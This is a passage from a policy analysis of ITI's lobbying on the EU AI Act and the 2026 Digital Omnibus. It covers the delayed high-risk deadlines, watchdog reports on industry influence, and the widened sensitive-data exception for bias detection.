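The argument for delay was strongest for high-risk systems. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) said that the harmonised standards would not be ready, that companies were still waiting for guidance and that several member states had not finished setting up their enforcement authorities. Without a delay, a company selling software to screen job applicants would have had to design its tests and paperwork before knowing what the standard would require, and might then have had to redo them. A large company can absorb that cost more easily than a start-up.

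The delay in the standards was also foreseeable. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that Voss and others had warned during the trilogue that the Act's deadlines were too tight. On this account, the lawmakers' bad planning was causing problems for the companies.

The same argument is weaker for GPAI models. The code was late, but the EU had published the duties in July 2024, and the Act gave companies a year without fines and two years to bring existing models into compliance. A company about to launch a new model still had barely three weeks to decide whether to sign the code, which makes ITI's request for some patience more reasonable than a call for a two-year suspension.

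CCIA Europe also warned that a rushed rollout would endanger the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030. That figure is an estimate of AI's whole contribution, not of the losses from the deadlines, so it is of little use in judging the benefits of a pause. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that several scholars fear the Act's compliance duties could slow the use of AI. This concern is more relevant, but it is mainly a reason to change the duties, since a delay only postpones their cost.

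### The case against delay

Delaying the rules most directly harms the people they are supposed to protect. If a hiring tool marks down an applicant for a career gap in 2027, the applicant can still rely on discrimination law, but may find it harder to discover or prove what went wrong because the tool's maker does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on testing and documentation. More than 50 organisations, including the European consumer group BEUC, wrote to Virkkunen in July 2025 that a delay would undermine "key accountability mechanisms", according to Euronews' *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* (2025).

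Some of these effects could be permanent. Soares (2026) points out in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the high-risk rules are not retroactive. Systems sold before the new deadline can stay exempt, in many cases until the maker significantly changes their design. A later deadline therefore exempts more products and gives companies a reason to launch early.

Delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, because a firm that spent money to be ready for August 2026 must compete for another 16 months with rivals that did not. Even discussing a delay did harm. Virkkunen said in June 2025 that uncertainty had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. Zenner criticised the deadlines but thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at "just a little bit of opposition".

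Opponents also feared that a delay would make it easier to weaken the rules. Liberties, a civil liberties group, said in its response to the Commission's autumn consultation, *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), that calls to stop the clock "must be rejected out of hand". The fear was well founded, since some supporters openly wanted a delay for this purpose. DIGITALEUROPE described the postponement as "a necessary pause to enable real simplification". After the EU adopted the postponement, Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) complained that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time" and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

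Whether weaker rules would be a loss depends on one's view of the original ones. If they are mostly paperwork, as many in industry believe, the extra time is a chance to correct a mistake. Either way, the late standards justify a pause, but only until the standards are ready.

### ITI's position on the 2026 omnibus

ITI's first known support for postponing the high-risk rules came on 10 April 2026, after both the Parliament and the Council had backed the idea. It came in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which was signed by fifteen associations, including CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, EuroISPA and the carmakers' association ACEA. ITI and BSA are the only two of the fifteen that also signed the spring 2025 statement and all three 2023 statements.

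The signatories welcomed the two institutions' agreement on "fixed compliance deadlines" of December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with those dates as the latest possible start. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they give companies the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

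In March, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) published a joint letter urging lawmakers to separate the delay from the rest of the omnibus and adopt it quickly, as they had done with the EU's sustainability reporting rules in 2025. The April signatories instead asked for a quick deal on the whole package, with several additions.

The most far-reaching position concerned Annex I, the list of product-safety laws. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU has to write the Act's requirements into each sector's own rules. The associations "fully" supported the Parliament's amendment to move Section A into Section B. They said this would avoid duplication and preserve high safety standards. That would be true only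 if the sector rules dealt with faults specific to AI, such as biased training data, or if the EU soon updated them to do so.

The signatories also wanted more time for labelling. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the Commission had proposed a grace period, a time in which companies need not yet comply. The associations asked for three changes:

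- a grace period of 12 months;
- the same relief for Article 50(4), under which deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text;
- coverage of new systems as well as existing ones.

Together, these changes would have turned a transition period for older products into a general postponement until August 2027. The associations argued that companies could not prepare properly while the guidance and a separate code on labelling were unfinished. This was the same reasoning as in 2025, applied to a different duty. They did not ask to suspend the GPAI duties, which had applied since the previous August.

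They did support one new restriction, a ban on AI systems for "nudification" (making fake nude images of real people), other non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They asked only that the ban be consistent with the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices.

Their last request was about the EU's public database of AI systems. A provider whose product falls within an Annex III area can conclude that it is not high-risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a common layout. Under the 2024 text, the provider must still register the product. The Commission had proposed to drop this duty, and the associations wanted lawmakers to return to that proposal. ITI had defended a similar filter for harmless uses in Canada in 2023. Without an entry in the database, outsiders would find it harder to notice a company that had wrongly exempted its own product, although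 registering a harmless tool does seem like needless work. The negotiators kept the registration duty in their deal of May 2026, which disappointed CCIA Europe (2026).

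## Disclosed documents, watchdog reports and the enacted law

### Three reports that do not name ITI

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, has repeatedly investigated lobbying on the AI Act. Four of its reports cover the negotiations, the code of practice and the Digital Omnibus. It produced the last two with LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims. Only the fourth mentions ITI.

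The first report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), dates from February 2023 and covers the period when the Council and the Parliament were working out their positions. It draws on access-to-documents requests, interviews with about a dozen insiders and experts, and the meetings that members of the European Parliament had declared. By mid-January 2023, members had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI, 56% of them with companies and trade associations. Google had the most, with 28, but the consumer group BEUC came second with 18. Most members did not have to declare their meetings, so the real total was probably higher.

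Schyns's main finding is that US technology companies tried to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. In July 2022 Google told the Commission that such systems "are not themselves high-risk". In September BSA promoted a letter against the Council's plans, and the US government sent the Council's presidency a paper with similar objections. In December the Council left the detailed rules for general-purpose AI to a later Commission decision. Schyns concludes that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect", but acknowledges that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how. The body of the report names BSA, DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope and DOT Europe, but not ITI.

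In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* examined the trilogue negotiations, using documents from the Swedish government, meeting records and interviews. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023: 84 with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The report argues that the largest companies used this access to weaken the planned rules on foundation models, and that industry pressure helped to secure a filter that lets providers decide for themselves that a system is not high-risk.

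Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' four-column format, with "Meta's suggestion" where the compromise text would go. In a paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules only on "the most capable category of models", four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Google wanted negotiators to reject that tier.

The report does not name ITI, and the companies' papers do not reliably show ITI's views. The statement ITI signed in November 2023 opposed a special category for the most capable models, a position closer to Google's than to Microsoft's.

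The third report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, appeared in April 2025, while the experts were finishing the GPAI code of practice. It relies on interviews with participants and on confidential lobby papers. Its main finding is that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while about 350 other organisations were limited to crowded online meetings in which they could not unmute themselves.

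Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for the code to treat "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as an optional risk, and the third draft did so. Of the four reports, the one that describes this request comes closest to tracing a change in an official text to particular lobbyists. It does not name ITI, and the joint statement that ITI signed on the third draft did not list discrimination among its examples. ITI may still have had indirect access to the workshops through Apple, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which were reportedly invited and appear in 2026 lists of ITI's members.

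### The 2026 analysis and its one quotation from ITI

The fourth investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 with the requests of technology companies and their associations. The two groups conclude that the Commission adopted "key lobbying messages" from Google, Microsoft, Meta and their lobby organisations.

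The analysis mentions ITI only once, quoting one sentence in the passage on sensitive data. The quotation links to a response on the Commission's consultation portal, so ITI evidently answered the autumn 2025 call for evidence. The quoted sentence does not show whether ITI also asked for a delay.

The section on delay quotes three other lobbyists. CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE each wanted the rules to start at least 12 months after standards or other support arrived. Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement. The analysis quotes DIGITALEUROPE and DOT Europe on the public database of AI systems. It therefore provides no evidence that ITI campaigned for a delay or a change to the database in 2025.

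The Business and Human Rights Centre invited ITI to respond to this analysis, but ITI did not. The invitation did not cover the three earlier reports. ITI may have seen little to dispute, since the analysis contained nothing specific about ITI except a sentence quoted from its own submission.

### Sensitive data: from Article 10(5) to Article 4a

EU data protection law forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. This can make it harder to test AI for discrimination. For example, a company may need to know applicants' ethnic origin to check whether its hiring tool ranks one group too low.

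Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act provided an exception for providers of high-risk systems. They could use special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits and strong security measures, such as pseudonymisation, restricted reuse of the data;
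- only authorised people had access, under strict controls;
- nobody else received the data;
- the provider deleted the data once it had corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ended;
- the provider recorded why it needed the data.

The exception did not cover deployers, systems outside the high-risk category or GPAI models. ITI wanted the EU to extend it "to the training of all AI systems and GPAI models". Google made almost the same request. ITI's sentence refers to "bias mitigation", so ITI apparently wanted the exception to cover more systems for the same purpose, not to create a general right to train AI on sensitive data.

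The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to replace Article 10(5) with a new two-paragraph Article 4a that kept the six conditions. The first paragraph kept the permission for providers of high-risk systems but lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The second extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, where "necessary and proportionate".

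Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote only the opening of the first paragraph, which concerns high-risk systems, and leave out the six conditions. They are right that the Commission wanted to widen the exception, but the evidence for this is in the second paragraph. Their heading, "Using your sensitive data to train AI", suggests a broader permission than Article 4a contained, although a separate proposal in the same package did deal with sensitive data in AI training. Their better objection is that statistical corrections often miss the many forms discrimination takes. If so, companies could collect more sensitive data without making their products much fairer.

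Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council kept the extension but restored the "strict necessity" threshold. The final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also requires that, for the newly covered companies, the bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

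| Text | Who may use the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(5), 2024 | Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary |
| ITI's request, 2025 | Companies training any AI system or GPAI model | None stated in the quoted sentence |
| Commission's Article 4a, 2025 | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Necessary; for the newly covered companies, also proportionate |
| Adopted Article 4a, 2026 | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Strictly necessary; for the newly covered companies, only for serious biases |

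ITI got the extension it wanted. The Commission went beyond the quoted request by including deployers and lowering the test, but only the inclusion of deployers remained in the enacted law.

When other companies use a language model to screen CVs, Article 4a now lets the model's developer use data on ethnic origin to look for bias, if it meets the conditions. Under the 2024 text, the maker of the hiring tool could rely on the exception, but the model's developer could not, because the model was not itself a high-risk system. The second paragraph of Article 4a "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, however. In 2023 the Parliament had wanted to require such checks from model developers, while ITI and its co-signatories opposed broad duties on models.

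### The adopted Digital Omnibus on AI

The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

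Besides postponing those rules, the European Union softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, so software that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not make the product's AI high-risk. It bans AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and specifies when a provider's safeguards are good enough to avoid the ban.

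The joint statement that ITI signed in April 2026 had supported the ban and the fixed dates for high-risk systems. Its more contested requests did less well:

- **Product-safety laws.** Of all the laws that the signatories wanted to move from Section A of Annex I to Section B, the EU moved only the one on machinery. For products still in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because sector law already offers equivalent protection.
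- **Labelling.** Instead of the 12-month grace period that the signatories wanted, or the six months that the Commission had proposed, the final law gives four, until 2 December 2026. It covers neither new systems nor the disclosure duties of deployers.
- **Registration.** The EU kept the registration duty that the signatories wanted to drop, but reduced the information that providers must file.

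On labelling and registration, the signatories ended up with less than the Commission had offered before they wrote.

### ITI's main requests and the results

The next table lists ITI's main requests since 2023. Most come from joint statements, so they show what ITI supported but not necessarily what it wanted most.

| Subject | What ITI asked for | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on models | With other associations in 2023: rules only for models in high-risk uses, and no special category for the most capable models | Duties for all GPAI models, and stricter ones for models with systemic risk |
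| Division of duties | With other associations in 2023: duties that fit each company's role, freedom to allocate them by contract, and a formal way to share information | Separate duties for providers and deployers, set by law; GPAI providers must inform companies that build on their models |
| High-risk duties | With other associations in April 2026: support for fixed, later dates | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
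| GPAI duties | With other associations in spring 2025, and alone that July: "sufficient time" to comply | Duties from 2 August 2025, as planned; no postponement in 2026 |

Whether the first row shows a defeat for industry depends on the starting point. Industry lost ground compared with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, but gained a good deal compared with the Parliament's text of June 2023. The Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, whereas the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory uses the second comparison when it says that negotiators "severely watered down" most of the binding obligations in December 2023.

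On the division of duties, the Act obliges model providers to share information, as the six associations had suggested in November 2023. But Parliament and Council did not follow the February statement's request to leave the basic allocation of duties to contracts.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the 2026 regulation did not suspend or defer the duties for GPAI models. CCIA Europe had explicitly asked for a suspension and ITI had not, so this was a bigger disappointment for CCIA Europe.

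### From a match to influence

Two of ITI's positions match the 2026 law well: the extension of the sensitive-data exception and the later dates for high-risk systems. If such matches count as evidence of influence, ITI's failures on labelling, registration and product-safety laws should count as evidence against it. *Article by article* does not make this check. It was written before the Parliament and the Council had settled their positions, so it could compare lobbyists' requests only with the Commission's proposal, which was more favourable to industry than the final law on several points.

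ITI's first known support for the delay came in April 2026, too late to have caused the Commission's proposal. ITI responded to the call for evidence before the proposal, but the only sentence quoted from that response is about sensitive data.

Other groups have better claims to having brought about the delay. DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had been "leading industry calls for AI Act simplification" since early 2025. In the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus EAIF Statement*, its president, Daniel Abbou, called the delay a response to "a long-standing demand by numerous European start-ups". Lobby groups have an incentive to exaggerate their success to their members, but both groups had at least asked for a delay. The Czech government had also proposed a two-year delay in June 2025.

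In its proposal, the Commission justified the delay by citing the lack of harmonised standards and guidance, and the late appointment of national authorities and the bodies that check high-risk systems. The standards were late, so the Commission had grounds to act even without a lobbying campaign. But it also said that consultations with companies and others had revealed these problems, and it received 513 responses to its autumn call for evidence. Lobbying may therefore have helped persuade the Commission that late standards justified a delay of this length. ITI's contribution cannot be separated from everyone else's.

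The sensitive-data case is somewhat stronger because the request was specific and came shortly before the proposal. But Google's request was just as specific and closer to the Commission's wording, since both refer to "bias detection and correction". Google is also an ITI member, so both submissions may reflect one company's wish. The Commission's stated reason was that systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate, and officials could have reached that conclusion on their own.

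After November 2025, national governments could also change the text. A document from the Council of the EU (2026) collects comments and drafting suggestions from 21 governments on one draft of the omnibus. Any change the Council made at this stage could have come from a government, a lobbyist who had persuaded that government, or the Council's own negotiators.

To show that ITI itself had influence, a researcher would need evidence that separates its influence from that of Google, DIGITALEUROPE and the rest. For Article 4a, the most useful documents would be the Commission's internal drafts from September to November 2025. It would be good evidence if the early drafts lacked the extension and a later one added it with a note citing ITI's response. A draft that already contained the extension before ITI responded would be strong evidence against the claim, unless ITI had privately requested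 it earlier.

For the 2024 Act, the best places to look are the minutes of ITI's meetings with Vestager's office in October 2022 and Jourová's office in November 2023, and any papers ITI left there. An ITI amendment that appeared first in those papers and then in an official text would be persuasive evidence of influence, especially if no other lobbyist had proposed it. So would an official's account of changing a draft because of ITI's arguments. Campaigners obtained similar papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta through the Swedish government, so files on ITI may exist in national archives as well as in Brussels.
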